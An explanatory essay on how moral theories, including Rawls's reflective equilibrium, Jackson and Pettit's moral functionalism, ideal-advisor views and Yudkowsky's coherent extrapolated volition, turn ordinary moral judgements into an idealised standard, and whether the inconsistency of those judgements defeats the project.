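# Extrapolating ordinary people's moral views into an idealised standard, and the objection that those views are incoherent

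## What it means to extrapolate ordinary moral views

To extrapolate a person's moral views is to work out what they would become if the person were better placed to judge, for example by knowing more of the facts, reflecting for longer, or noticing that two of his opinions contradict each other. Several ethical theories start with what ordinary people think about right and wrong, correct it in this way, and use the result as their standard, rather than present opinion or some authority outside human thought. Critics worry that people who seldom reason about ethics may be too inconsistent in their judgments and actions for this process to give a definite result, and that if it does give one, those same people may find it repugnant.

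The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simple case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky describes what went wrong in several ways: Fred will be disappointed; he will later wish he had chosen B; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along; and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. This correction to Fred's request is so small that people make it without noticing and just say that he wants box B.

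A moral opinion can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a man approves of blood revenge between families only because he believes it deters killing. In fact, each killing provokes the next, and he would stop approving if he were convinced of that. Arbital's online reference article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a similar man, who wants revenge on a rival family until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes his mind.

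The word "only" matters because the man may also think that his brother's killer deserves to die. In that case, the facts about deterrence remove one of his reasons and leave the other, and they do not by themselves settle what he would then conclude. The several descriptions of Fred's mistake can also lead to different answers about revenge, although they all lead to the same answer about the diamond. The avenger might look back on his revenge with satisfaction for the rest of his life, and yet have chosen against it had he known its effects beforehand.

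### The four steps

Getting from one man and two boxes to the moral views of a population takes four steps.

Someone must choose the extrapolation base, which means deciding whose views count and which of their views to include. The base might include every opinion these people hold, or only their considered judgements, the ones they make calmly, with the relevant facts and without a personal stake. It might also include what they do as well as what they say. This step produces a list of the population's judgements, perhaps with a record of their choices.

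The next step is to remove the contradictions from that list, which may produce more than one result. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, and also that one ought to lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, can become consistent by giving up either belief, and the two beliefs alone do not determine which should go.

Idealising starts with a person's consistent views and works out what views they would hold after some improvement. According to Arbital, the three main improvements in Yudkowsky's version for a single person are more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding. The article excludes arguments that work by "hacking" the brain, so whoever carries out the extrapolation already needs some way of telling good persuasion from bad.

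Finally, combining turns many people's idealised views into one collective view, or shows that there is none. If the views converge as they improve, little work remains. Otherwise, combining them requires an aggregation rule, such as a vote or a weighting by strength of feeling.

The steps do not always come in this order. Learning a fact can remove a contradiction or create a new one, so theorists tend to make views consistent and idealise them at the same time. Most of the procedure is unnecessary in Fred's case, because he is one person with one wish, no contradiction and one missing fact.

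### Four theories that use them

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting his judgements and general principles until they fit each other. The philosopher John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The narrow form mostly tidies up the judgements a person started with. The wide form also requires him to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics.

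Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, hold that moral words such as "right" get their meaning from their place in folk morality, the network of everyday beliefs about what is right, how to reason about it and how it moves people to act. Since parts of that network may be mistaken or contradictory, Jackson and Pettit tie the meaning to what Jackson named mature folk morality, the version that would remain once the errors and contradictions were removed.

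An ideal-advisor theory defines what is good for a person as what an improved version of that person would want for him. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which reprints his 1986 essay on moral realism, gives an example that closely parallels the diamond. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk, but he is dehydrated, and a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Rosati (1995) uses the label "Ideal Advisor" for a family of such views, from Henry Sidgwick's through Rawls's and Richard Brandt's to Railton's.

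Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to say what a very powerful AI should be built to do. Under this proposal, the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together", to the extent that those wishes agree. Arbital lists the other three theories as CEV's closest antecedents in academic philosophy.

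| | Base | Consistency | Idealisation | Combining people | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | One person's considered judgements | Mutual adjustment of judgements and principles | In the wide form, rival theories and arguments | Not required | A method of inquiry |
| Moral functionalism | Folk morality | Removal of contradictions | Reflection and argument over time | Hoped-for convergence | A theory of what "right" means |
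| Ideal-advisor theories | One person's wants | An advisor who makes no errors of reasoning | Full and vivid information | Not required for one person's good | An account of what a person's good consists in |
| CEV | Everyone now alive | Less weight for self-contradictory wishes | Knowledge, faster thought, growth in company | Action only where wishes agree | A rule for action |

Ideal-advisor theories fit this scheme least well. They identify what is good for a person, such as fluids for Lonnie, which does not yet settle what is morally right. Railton does build an account of moral rightness on his account of a person's good, as Loeb (1995) notes. For present purposes, the ideal-advisor view is close to a theory of meaning, since it too identifies a value with the result of an extrapolation. CEV is also unusual in how it treats inconsistency. Yudkowsky measures how self-contradictory each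 person's wishes are, which he calls muddle, and gives muddled wishes less weight rather than requiring them to become consistent first.

### Meaning, inquiry and action

A theory of what "right" means, a method for finding out what is right, and a rule for what to do are different things, so an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

One objection is that nobody could ever carry out the extrapolation, because no one has full information or the time to think everything through. This has little force against a theory of meaning. A beach has a definite number of grains of sand even though nobody will count them, and Arbital treats rightness in the same way. People cannot run the process, so they stay uncertain about what is right, but there is still something for them to be uncertain about. The objection is far more serious for CEV, because an AI cannot act on a result that it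 cannot even approximate. Yudkowsky accepts this and wants the system to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate.

An older objection, a version of the philosopher G. E. Moore's open-question argument, concerns the meaning of "right". If "right" simply meant "what I would approve of after full reflection", then it should be trivial to ask whether the things I would approve of after full reflection are right, and the question does not seem trivial. Arbital's reply is that two expressions can refer to the same thing without this being obvious, and it may take long thought to see it. Someone who favours CEV as a rule for action need not settle this dispute, because there are reasons for CEV that don't depend on what "right" means. Two of Yudkowsky's reasons are that programmers have no special right to impose their own morality on everyone else, and that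 people should have no motive to fight over the AI's starting instructions.

Lasting disagreement poses a different problem for each of these accounts. Jackson and Pettit concede that there may turn out to be several mature moralities, each consistent and none shared by all, and that some moral disputes would then be merely verbal. They regard this as a real drawback. Disagreement is a smaller problem for a defender of reflective equilibrium. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents the method as an account of when a belief is justified rather than of truth, and two people can be justified in beliefs that conflict. Under CEV, disagreement mainly means that the AI does less.

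Yudkowsky offers CEV as a starting procedure, a qualification that critics can easily overlook. Its purpose is to find out what procedure humanity would want, which might not be CEV. Showing that CEV would make a poor permanent government therefore doesn't show that it would be a poor place to start.

### Consistent, coherent, and five ways to fall short

Judgements are consistent when they can all be true together, and choices are consistent when one stable ranking of the options could produce them. Coherence asks for more. On the account in the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, consistency is a weak requirement, and a coherent set of beliefs must also contain some that support or best explain others. "Torture is wrong" and "promises should be kept" are consistent, but neither lends the other any help. Add a principle that explains both, perhaps that nobody should be treated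 as a mere tool, and the set begins to cohere. So a person can be perfectly consistent and still have no more than a heap of unrelated opinions. (In the name "coherent extrapolated volition" the word has another sense, namely strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes.)

Inconsistency comes in at least five kinds:

- Between judgements: a woman holds that one may never kill an innocent person, and also that a pilot may shoot down a hijacked airliner to save a city.
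- Between choices: a donor prefers the hospital to the school, the school to the shelter, and the shelter to the hospital.
- Across time: a man condemns assisted suicide in March and approves of it in May, having learnt nothing new in between.
- Between words and conduct: Fred, in another of Yudkowsky's examples, says that hatred is never a reason to kill, and decides to kill Steve because he hates him.
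- Between people: one neighbour thinks abortion permissible and the other thinks it wrong.

These problems are not equally damaging, and they affect different steps. The second step is meant to deal with conflicting judgements and circular choices. Jackson and Pettit give the standard example of conflicting judgements, which is people's first responses to variations on the trolley problem, imagined cases in which saving several people means that one person dies. Instability over time is partly a problem for choosing the base. According to another encyclopedia article, *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person following Rawls's method drops unstable judgements before the adjusting starts.

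The gap between words and conduct is harder to classify. Fred may not believe what he says, or he may believe it and fail to live up to it. Only in the first case is his stated view the wrong thing to put into the base. Yudkowsky looks beyond what Fred says. He supposes that one could look inside Fred's mind, finds a lasting wish to be free of hatred, and concludes that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. He therefore leaves the killing out of what Fred wants on reflection. When neighbours disagree, by contrast, each may be entirely consistent, and the difficulty appears only when somebody tries to combine their views.

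Whether an extrapolated standard deserves any authority depends on whether anyone can build a coherent standard out of ordinary moral views, whether the kinds and amount of inconsistency that ordinary people actually show prevent this, and whether the people who held those views would accept the result. Fred would accept the change to his view once he had looked into both boxes, but a moral view may have to change much more than his did, and the person who holds it may no longer recognise it as their own.

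## Everyday morality as the starting material

Correcting a population's moral views requires first deciding whose views to collect and what counts as a moral view. Some philosophers include only people who judge well, because their views should need less correction, while others include everyone. The choice has lasting effects because people who are left out can influence the result only if those included would come to want that.

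### Thoughtful people and competent judges

The British philosopher W. D. Ross started from the "moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he thought that these convictions play the same role in ethics as sense perceptions do in natural science. He thought some of them amounted to knowledge, so a theorist shouldn't discard them just to make moral thinking tidier. He didn't think they were all true, or even all consistent, but he would drop one only when it conflicted with another that stood up better to reflection.

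At other times Ross appealed to the "plain man", who may not be the same as the educated person. He often objected to rival theories, such as the view that one should always produce the most good, because they clash with what plain men think. When people decide whether to keep a promise, for example, they think more about having made it than about the good that keeping it will do. If educated reflection can overrule the plain man, a clash with his opinions counts for less against a rival theory. Ross also suggested that some of the strongest moral revulsions might be relics of forgotten "totems and fetishes", which is a reason to be wary of strong feelings in anyone, educated or not.

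Twenty years before *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls tried to say more exactly whose judgements should count. The base in Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) consists of certain judgements made by "competent moral judges", who meet four conditions:

- They have at least normal intelligence. Rawls sets the bar no higher because he assumes that ordinary people have moral insight too.
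- They know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and they know the particular facts of any case they judge.
- They are reasonable: they use inductive logic to decide what to believe, look for reasons on both sides, reconsider when they meet new arguments, and try to allow for their own biases.
- They have sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, from experience or imagination, and they weigh each interest as carefully as if it were their own.

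Even a competent judge's opinions go in only if they are considered judgements, for which Rawls sets seven further conditions.

| Condition on the judgement | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding either way | Fear gets in the way of justice |
| The judge has nothing immediate and personal to gain | So does partiality |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one | People have had a chance to reflect on familiar problems |
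| The judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair hearing | Without the facts, a just decision is a matter of luck |
| The judge feels certain | Judgements that seem confused even to their makers are less worth studying |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places | Nobody should be confident about a judgement on which competent people disagree |
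| The judge did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle | Judgements that a principle produced cannot be an honest test of it |

The next task is to find what Rawls calls an explication of these judgements, a set of principles that any competent person could apply to the same cases to reach the same verdict in each. A critic can show that an explication fails only by producing a considered judgement that it contradicts or cannot yield.

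These restrictions keep out much inconsistency. The man who condemned assisted suicide in March and approved of it in May contributes no judgments on that subject. Reactions to the trolley problem are also left out, because Rawls excludes all hypothetical cases.

They also risk assuming the answer. Rawls saw that if he defined competent judges as people who accept certain principles, he could not then support those principles by pointing out that competent judges agree with them. He therefore chose traits that help people to find things out, and he criticised ideologies for treating moral knowledge as the property of one race or class. But his condition about sympathy also rules people out for their moral opinions. A believer in caste may be clever, well informed and open to argument, and Rawls's definition still excludes him because he thinks some people's interests deserve less care than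 others'.

The requirement that competent judges agree has a similar effect. Rawls imagines a type of case that a third of them decide one way and a third the opposite way, while the rest cannot decide. The requirement excludes all judgements about such cases from the base. If a theorist later finds impressive agreement in the base, part of that agreement is due to his own selection.

Alican (2017) makes the related complaint in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* that from this early paper onwards Rawls reached more doctrinaire results than his method should have allowed. O'Neil defends the reliance on consensus in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* against R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, who accused Rawls of subjectivism. O'Neil argues that objectivity requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that any such procedure must appeal to a moral consensus at some point.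 Even if O'Neil is right, someone still has to explain why the consensus of these particular people should count.

### Everyone now alive

Yudkowsky's CEV includes every living human, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defends this boundary against both wider and narrower ones. The base includes young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and people whose frozen bodies doctors might one day revive. None of them can support or oppose the project. The article defends including them partly because ignoring powerless living people seems like something a "jerk" would do, and partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. Their relatives might also take offence if the project left them out. "Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary, which matters because the boundary is meant to be a Schelling point, an option that people would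 settle on without negotiating.

Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals:

- Including them could build a mistake into the procedure. If people would come to care about animals on reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway.
- An extrapolated animal might want something dreadful.
- Not everyone cares about animals. Those who do can spend their own share of influence on protecting them, which seems fairer to the rest.

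Arbital admits that the first two arguments prove too much. The project's contributors could use them to justify extrapolating only themselves, since their own improved wishes would look after everyone else if doing so were right. The argument therefore depends on the third reason, which Arbital supports with the political point that animals do not sponsor the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry with people who seem to be taking over the world. The dead can't protest either, and the living can decide to count them if that would be fair.

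The same political point applies to a baby. If the power to protest decides who is included, babies and uncontacted tribes should be excluded too. Many animals should be included if the criterion is living in the future that the AI shapes. Apart from simplicity and the feelings of relatives, the only reason to include powerless humans but not animals is the conviction that neglecting the humans is worse. Most people probably share this conviction, but it is a moral judgement, and it helps determine whose views are extrapolated before any extrapolation takes place. CEV therefore still makes a moral assumption, though it assumes far less than Rawls did in 1951.

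A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that "everyone alive" is an obvious choice. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include every human who has ever lived, and someone with many children might include future generations. The commenter adds that, if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Equal shares would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

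Jackson's folk morality is the body of moral belief that a community holds in common, whereas CEV starts with each mind separately. Two neighbours who disagree about abortion would therefore give CEV two inputs, but folk morality would include only what they agree on. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, points out that Jackson's approach relies on ordinary people agreeing about the things that matter. Philosophers who disagree about what "people" would say can ask the passengers on a Melbourne tram, but that doesn't help if the passengers disagree too.

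### Following rules without being able to state them

An inclusive base contains many people who rarely reason about ethics and could not state a moral principle. The usual explanation of how they can still contribute is a comparison with grammar. English speakers say "a big red car" and find "a red big car" odd, although few could give the rule for ordering adjectives. A linguist works out the rule from what sounds right to speakers and doesn't need their theories of grammar.

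In 1951 Rawls compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how people should weigh evidence. In *A Theory of Justice* he compared describing someone's sense of justice with describing a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. In both cases the principles that match people's verdicts may go far beyond anything those people could state. The legal scholar John Mikhail later developed the comparison into a psychological theory in *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). He wants to describe what causes people's moral judgements, and he thinks the causes are unconscious rules in their minds. In the 1951 paper, by contrast, Rawls said that an explication is not a theory about the causes of people's judgements.

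Mikhail's main evidence comes from the trolley problem. Most people think that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but may not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Many of them cannot explain the difference. Mikhail attributes it to an unstated rule that treats harm used as a means more strictly than harm foreseen as a side effect. On that view, two answers that seem to conflict may both follow from one rule. So before calling people's verdicts inconsistent, a critic has to check whether a rule those people cannot state would produce them all.

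Robinson distinguishes the truisms that people repeat about morality from the way they actually use moral words. A man may say that morality is "all relative" and then condemn a cheating landlord without hesitation. If the remark has no effect on his other judgements, it probably doesn't belong in the starting material. Observing everyday use on the scale required would take what Robinson calls an army of linguists, so philosophers usually describe cases and ask what people would say about them. But people answering a philosopher's question may fall back on religion or popular philosophy that plays little part in their ordinary judgements.

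Grammar is a poor guide to whether moral rules drawn from people's judgements deserve authority. If all English speakers began to say "a red big car", it would become correct English, whereas slavery doesn't become right because everyone in a society approves of it. People accept that different dialects have different rules, but those who disagree about euthanasia usually think the other side is mistaken. Learning the rule for ordering adjectives gives a speaker no reason to stop following it, while someone who learns that his verdicts on beggars depend on their skin colour has an excellent reason to change them. Rawls accepted this last difference to some extent, allowing that people may want to revise even their considered judgements once they see the principles behind them.

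### How moral functionalism defines "right"

Moral functionalism uses everyday moral competence to define moral words. Jackson and Pettit think that children learn these words by learning three kinds of clause:

- Input clauses lead from a non-moral description to a moral one. An example is that killing is typically wrong.
- Internal-role clauses connect moral descriptions with each other. An example is that doing what is best is always permissible.
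- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. An example is that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Parents teach all three kinds of clause when they point out examples of bad behaviour, show a child how to reason about them, and make clear what someone who calls an act wrong is expected to do about it. Philosophers disagree about the details. Some think people must always do what is best, while others think this can demand too much. Jackson and Pettit reply that such disputes are about which internal-role clauses are correct, and that both sides accept some such clauses.

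Jackson and Pettit find support for this view in how philosophers argue about utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics object that it could justify punishing an innocent person (an input clause), that it never permits doing less than the best (an internal-role clause), and that nobody could live by it (an output clause). Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians answered every such objection to everyone's satisfaction, the argument would be over, because nothing else could count against the theory. This would be easy to explain if the clauses give moral words their meaning.

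To turn the clauses into a definition, write all of them as one long sentence, T(M₁, …, Mₙ), in which M₁ to Mₙ are the moral terms. Then replace each moral term with a variable and state that some properties fit the pattern. The result is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T(x₁, …, xₙ)

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". If xᵢ is the variable that replaced "right", Jackson and Pettit's definition, which they label (A), is:

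(A) y is right if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ & T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

An act is right if and only if it has the property that fills the place of "rightness" in folk morality. The formal version of this definition uses no moral words after "if and only if".

A very small morality shows how this works. Suppose that it has two moral terms, "wrong" and "permissible", and three clauses:

1. Killing for money is wrong. (Input)
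2. Every act is either wrong or permissible, and no act is both. (Internal role)
3. People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it. (Output)

Its Ramsey sentence states that there are two properties, x₁ and x₂, such that killing for money has x₁, every act has exactly one of the two, and people tend to avoid acts they believe have x₁. An act is wrong if it has the first property in such a pair.

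Several pairs of properties might fit. The property x₁ could be "causing more suffering than it prevents", with x₂ as its absence. In a country that forbids murder, x₁ could also be "breaking the law". Suppose someone illegally hides a runaway slave and so prevents much suffering. The act is wrong under the legal pair and permissible under the suffering pair, and definition (A), taken literally, allows both. Robinson's version of the method avoids this by requiring that only one set of properties fit. A real folk morality also has far more clauses, which narrow the choice. For example, adding "hiding a runaway slave is permissible, whatever the law says" would rule out the legal pair.

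Contradictions cause the opposite problem. Suppose the community also believes that a hired soldier who kills for his pay acts permissibly. His act has x₁ by clause 1 and x₂ by the new clause, but clause 2 rules out having both. No pair of properties fits, so the Ramsey sentence is false. Definition (A) then implies that nothing is wrong, including murdering someone for his wallet. One contradiction about soldiers leaves every moral word in the community with nothing to apply to. Philosophers call the view that moral words apply to nothing an error theory, and Robinson says that anyone who attributes an inconsistent theory to ordinary people has to accept it.

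Jackson and Pettit avoid this result by accepting properties that fit the clauses closely enough. When physicists split the atom, they gave up the idea that atoms are indivisible but went on believing in atoms. The community could likewise make an exception for soldiers, or decide that soldiers who kill for pay do wrong. Either change removes the contradiction, but the two give different accounts of what "wrong" means, and the definition alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

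### From folk morality to mature folk morality

Mature folk morality is supposed to settle such choices. In a passage from *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) that Robinson quotes, Jackson describes it as where folk morality will end up after debate and critical reflection, or would end up if people kept at it and did not die out too soon.

Yablo points out in *Red, Bitter, Best* that the standard can't simply be whatever future moralists will conclude. They might give in to self-interest or be taken in by bad analogies, and people today have not agreed to accept their conclusions, but would defer, at most, to people who had thought things through carefully, reasonably and with due concern for everyone. But "reasonable" and "due concern" are evaluative terms, which the definition was supposed to avoid. Jackson could try to define "reasonable" in the same way, by the theory of reasonableness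 that people would reach if they developed their present one as reasonably as possible, but that is circular. In *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, Hatzimoysis (2002) raises the same problem for "critical" reflection and "fair" debate.

This circularity most damages the claim that moral words can be defined in non-moral terms. Someone who only wants a standard to extrapolate towards could use "reasonable" in its ordinary sense and accept that the standard contains a value judgement. Even so, people would need to agree roughly on what good reflection is. Robinson notes that a shared commitment to "critical reflection" doesn't give people a shared moral concept if they have different ideas of what such reflection involves. Rawls had to decide who was competent before he collected any judgements. Jackson includes everyone's judgements, but he later faces much the same decision about which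 ways of changing people's minds count as improvements.

Tying present meanings to a future theory also has the odd consequence that some moral mistakes become misuses of words. Hatzimoysis considers a man who says that rightness is helping your friends and harming your enemies. Suppose that mature folk morality rejects this. We would naturally say that the man is mistaken, but if the mature theory fixes what "right" means, he has misused the word. Hatzimoysis thinks that this would be acceptable in a proposal to reform moral language, but makes the theory implausible as a description of how people already speak. Jackson and Pettit reply that meaning and judgement are never so separate, because people who disagree about which substances are poisonous must still agree on what it takes to be poisonous. This reply helps only if people already agree on what it takes to be right.

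Jackson himself sometimes gives present beliefs this role. In another passage that Robinson quotes, someone decides to testify for Jones because refusing would betray a friendship. Jackson says that people now use such principles to settle moral arguments and could not argue sensibly without them, though the principles may change later. If so, it is hard to see why a different, future set of principles should determine what today's argument is about.

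### When mature moralities differ

Jackson and Pettit have two answers to the worry that people disagree too much to share any moral meanings. The hopeful answer is that reflection will eventually produce substantial agreement on all three kinds of clause. They point out that philosophers who publish books on ethics must think they have some chance of convincing their readers. Michael Smith also ties moral claims to agreement among fully rational people. Yablo thinks the evidence supports a weaker claim, that people have reason to keep arguing as long as they hope for agreement, even if they don't expect it.

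Jackson and Pettit's other answer is to concede that there may be several mature moralities, in which case some moral disputes would be only about words. They expect these moralities to overlap enough for many other disagreements to remain genuine.

Robinson tests this concession with an argument about voluntary euthanasia. Argle thinks human life is sacrosanct and helping someone to die is always wrong. Bargle thinks the right act is the one that maximises well-being and minimises suffering, within limits set by values such as autonomy, and that helping someone to die is often right. Robinson supposes that neither has made a mistake about the facts or in reasoning, and that further reflection would lead them to different mature moralities.

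Argle and Bargle may each already mean what the members of his own future moral community would mean. If so, they are talking past each other, like two people who argue about "the bank" when one means a riverbank and the other a savings bank. Nobody today knows which communities there will be or who belongs to which, so nobody can tell whether any particular moral argument is genuine. Alternatively, present speakers may not yet belong to any such community. Then either their present judgements fix what they mean, and mature folk morality plays no part in fixing it, or their words are vague on exactly the questions where the future communities differ, which are likely to include euthanasia.

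Hatzimoysis considers whether the functionalist could define moral words using only the beliefs that all moralities share. This would let people with different moralities disagree in a common language. But these shared beliefs might be little more than statements such as "the just person does the morally right thing", which connect moral words to each other but give hardly any information about which acts are right.

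Jackson and Pettit reply that every theory of moral language has this problem, since we always have to investigate whether two people mean the same thing by "right". This is true, but the investigation is much harder on their own theory. If calling something good expresses approval, as expressivists believe, we can tell from people's behaviour whether they use the word to express the same attitude. But nobody can observe the moral theory a person would accept at the end of an ideal debate.

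Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons sharpen the difficulty with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts Hilary Putnam's story about a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is not H₂O. When people there say "water" they mean their own liquid, so they do not disagree with people on Earth about what water is. In Horgan and Timmons's version, people on both planets use "right" and "wrong" to guide conduct, but the property that plays the "rightness" role in Earth's mature morality concerns the consequences of acts, while in the twin planet's it concerns duties. Moral functionalism implies that "right", like "water", means different things on the two planets. Yet if a visitor from the twin planet condemned an act that people on Earth approve of, most of us would think that the visitor disagreed with them.

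A functionalist can reply that the two moralities would still share many clauses, so plenty of the arguments between the planets would be genuine. For the rest, Robinson suggests that there can be "a kind of disagreement" even when the two statements do not contradict each other. The visitor wants people to stop doing something they intend to keep doing, and this is a real conflict whatever the words mean. I think this explains why the two sides would keep arguing, but it means giving up the idea that at least one of them must be mistaken. Argle and Bargle would both find that hard to accept about euthanasia.

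## The incoherence objection and what it would show

Argle and Bargle disagree about euthanasia, but Robinson supposes that each has thought his own view through. Many people hold moral opinions that contradict each other, or that they fail to act on, and some critics conclude that nobody could extrapolate a standard from such material. The argument has four steps:

1. An extrapolation of a person's moral views has to start from that person's actual judgements and conduct.
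2. People who seldom reason about ethics make judgements that contradict each other, and they often act against them.
3. Contradictory material does not determine one consistent set of views.
4. So extrapolating the views of such people gives no definite result.

One commenter in the online discussion *CEV* makes a short version of this argument against Yudkowsky, objecting that his proposal assumes coherent preferences, which people do not in fact have. How far step 2 is true is a question for experiments. But even if it is entirely true, "no definite result" could mean three different things:

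- There is nothing to extrapolate. The contradictions go so deep that no procedure could get any moral view out of the person at all.
- There are too many ways to extrapolate. Several consistent views fit the person's opinions, and the opinions alone do not pick one.
- The result would not be the person's own view. Someone could make her opinions consistent, but only by changing them so much that they would no longer be hers.

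If there is nothing to extrapolate, reflective equilibrium, moral functionalism, ideal-advisor theories and CEV all fail, since each needs some ordinary view or wish to start from. If there are too many ways to extrapolate, a theorist needs a reason to prefer one of them, or must use only what they have in common. If the result is not the person's own view, it may still be a good morality, but nobody can defend it to her as what she really thinks.

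Yudkowsky has rough measures for three kinds of trouble in extrapolating a person's wishes. Muddle is self-contradiction. Spread is how unpredictable an extrapolated wish is, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. Wishes can be muddled but still predictable. In another of his examples, a man who is given a banana tomorrow won't want it, but if he isn't given one he will complain that he wanted it. Anyone who knows him can predict both reactions. Similarly, a woman with two contradictory opinions might always give up the same one when somebody points out the contradiction, even though giving up either would resolve it. Step 3 would then be true of what her opinions imply but might be false of what she would come to think.

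### Three judgements about a trolley

Suppose that a woman accepts all of the following:

- P: It is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people.
- D: It is permissible to divert the trolley away from five people and towards one.
- S: The two cases do not differ in any way that matters to whether the act is permissible.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. She can become consistent by giving up one of them, and she needn't give up more than one. A repair is a largest consistent part of an inconsistent set of judgements, in the sense that adding back anything dropped would restore the contradiction. This set has three repairs:

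| She gives up | She keeps | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| P | D and S | Pushing the man is permissible |
| D | P and S | Diverting the trolley is wrong |
| S | P and D | The cases differ in some way that matters |

Mikhail's rule about means and side effects suggests that she would give up S. Someone who thinks only the number of deaths matters would give up P.

The best argument that there is nothing to extrapolate relies on the rule in standard logic that every statement follows from a contradiction. If the woman accepted P, D and S and everything that follows from them, she would have to accept both that torture is admirable and that it isn't. An extrapolation that kept all these conclusions would approve of everything, so it would not give us a standard. But she doesn't reason like this, and an extrapolation doesn't have to either. Each repair removes the contradiction, so the proof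 that torture is admirable no longer works.

Now suppose that she has ten conflicts of this kind, and that they are independent, so that settling one leaves her free to settle the others in any way. Each conflict has three possible repairs, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to repair all ten. If she makes 1,000 moral judgements altogether, the conflicts involve only 30 of them. Every combination of repairs gives up ten judgements and keeps 990, including the 970 that play no part in any conflict. If "torture is wrong" is among the 970, she keeps it whichever repairs are right. Her inconsistency therefore shows that there are many ways to extrapolate her views about trolleys and nine other subjects, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to extrapolate.

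The number of possible repairs is a poor guide to how serious the incoherence is. Suppose her ten conflicts all depend on one general claim, that it never matters whether a harm is a means or a side effect. She could give up that claim and keep all twenty verdicts, or keep the claim and give up one verdict from each of the ten pairs, which she can do in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. That makes 1,025 possible repairs instead of 59,049, though she has just as many conflicts.

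One contradiction can be far worse than many separate ones. Suppose a student makes a thousand judgements of the form "this is wrong" but also believes that nothing is really wrong. To become consistent, he must drop either the sweeping belief or all thousand judgements, and these two repairs have nothing in common. Showing that there is nothing to extrapolate therefore requires a contradiction that affects all of a person's moral opinions, which a list of separate puzzles does not provide, however long it is. Even the student's case is ambiguous, because his sweeping belief may have no effect on how he judges anyone, as when a man says morality is "all relative" but still condemns his landlord.

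### Whose view it is afterwards

A woman who gives up ten judgements out of 1,000 should easily recognise the rest as hers, but it matters who chooses the ten. Two philosophers could each make her views consistent, one by dropping P and the other by dropping D, and both could claim to have worked out what she really thinks about killing one to save five. If nothing about her favours either repair, the answer depends more on the philosopher than on her, so the extrapolated view may not be her own, at least on the disputed questions.

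Larger changes usually come from learning. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know whether a random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Enough education might turn the first into the second, but it is hard to see why the computer scientist's interests should count as what the hunter-gatherer wanted all along. In a similar case, Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer, how to program an AI. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, different possible future Freds would probably give different answers, and he might not recognise any of them as himself. But Fred's current wishes already bear on the question, since he wouldn't want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips.

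Yudkowsky therefore grades extrapolated results by their distance from the person's present views. The person would readily agree with a short-distance result once someone explained it. He would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance result, which would then seem obvious. He would find a long-distance result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful human should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred still disagrees after hearing the argument, his decision is final.

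This doesn't depend on Fred being inconsistent. A hunter-gatherer with perfectly consistent opinions would change just as much if he learnt computer science. The worry that an idealised view will not be the person's own is therefore mostly about idealising, and showing that ordinary people contradict themselves adds little to it.

### Circular choices

Someone can also choose inconsistently without asserting anything contradictory. Arbital imagines a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the three toppings could produce these choices. The case is realistic, because experimenters can arrange three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. Arbital suggests four ways of helping such a person anyway:

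- Offer all three toppings at once and hand over whichever the person picks.
- Find out which pizza the person would enjoy most.
- Let the person choose, and concentrate on making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
- Explain circular preferences to the person, point out this one, and ask again. If the answer depends heavily on how one explains it, go back to one of the other methods.

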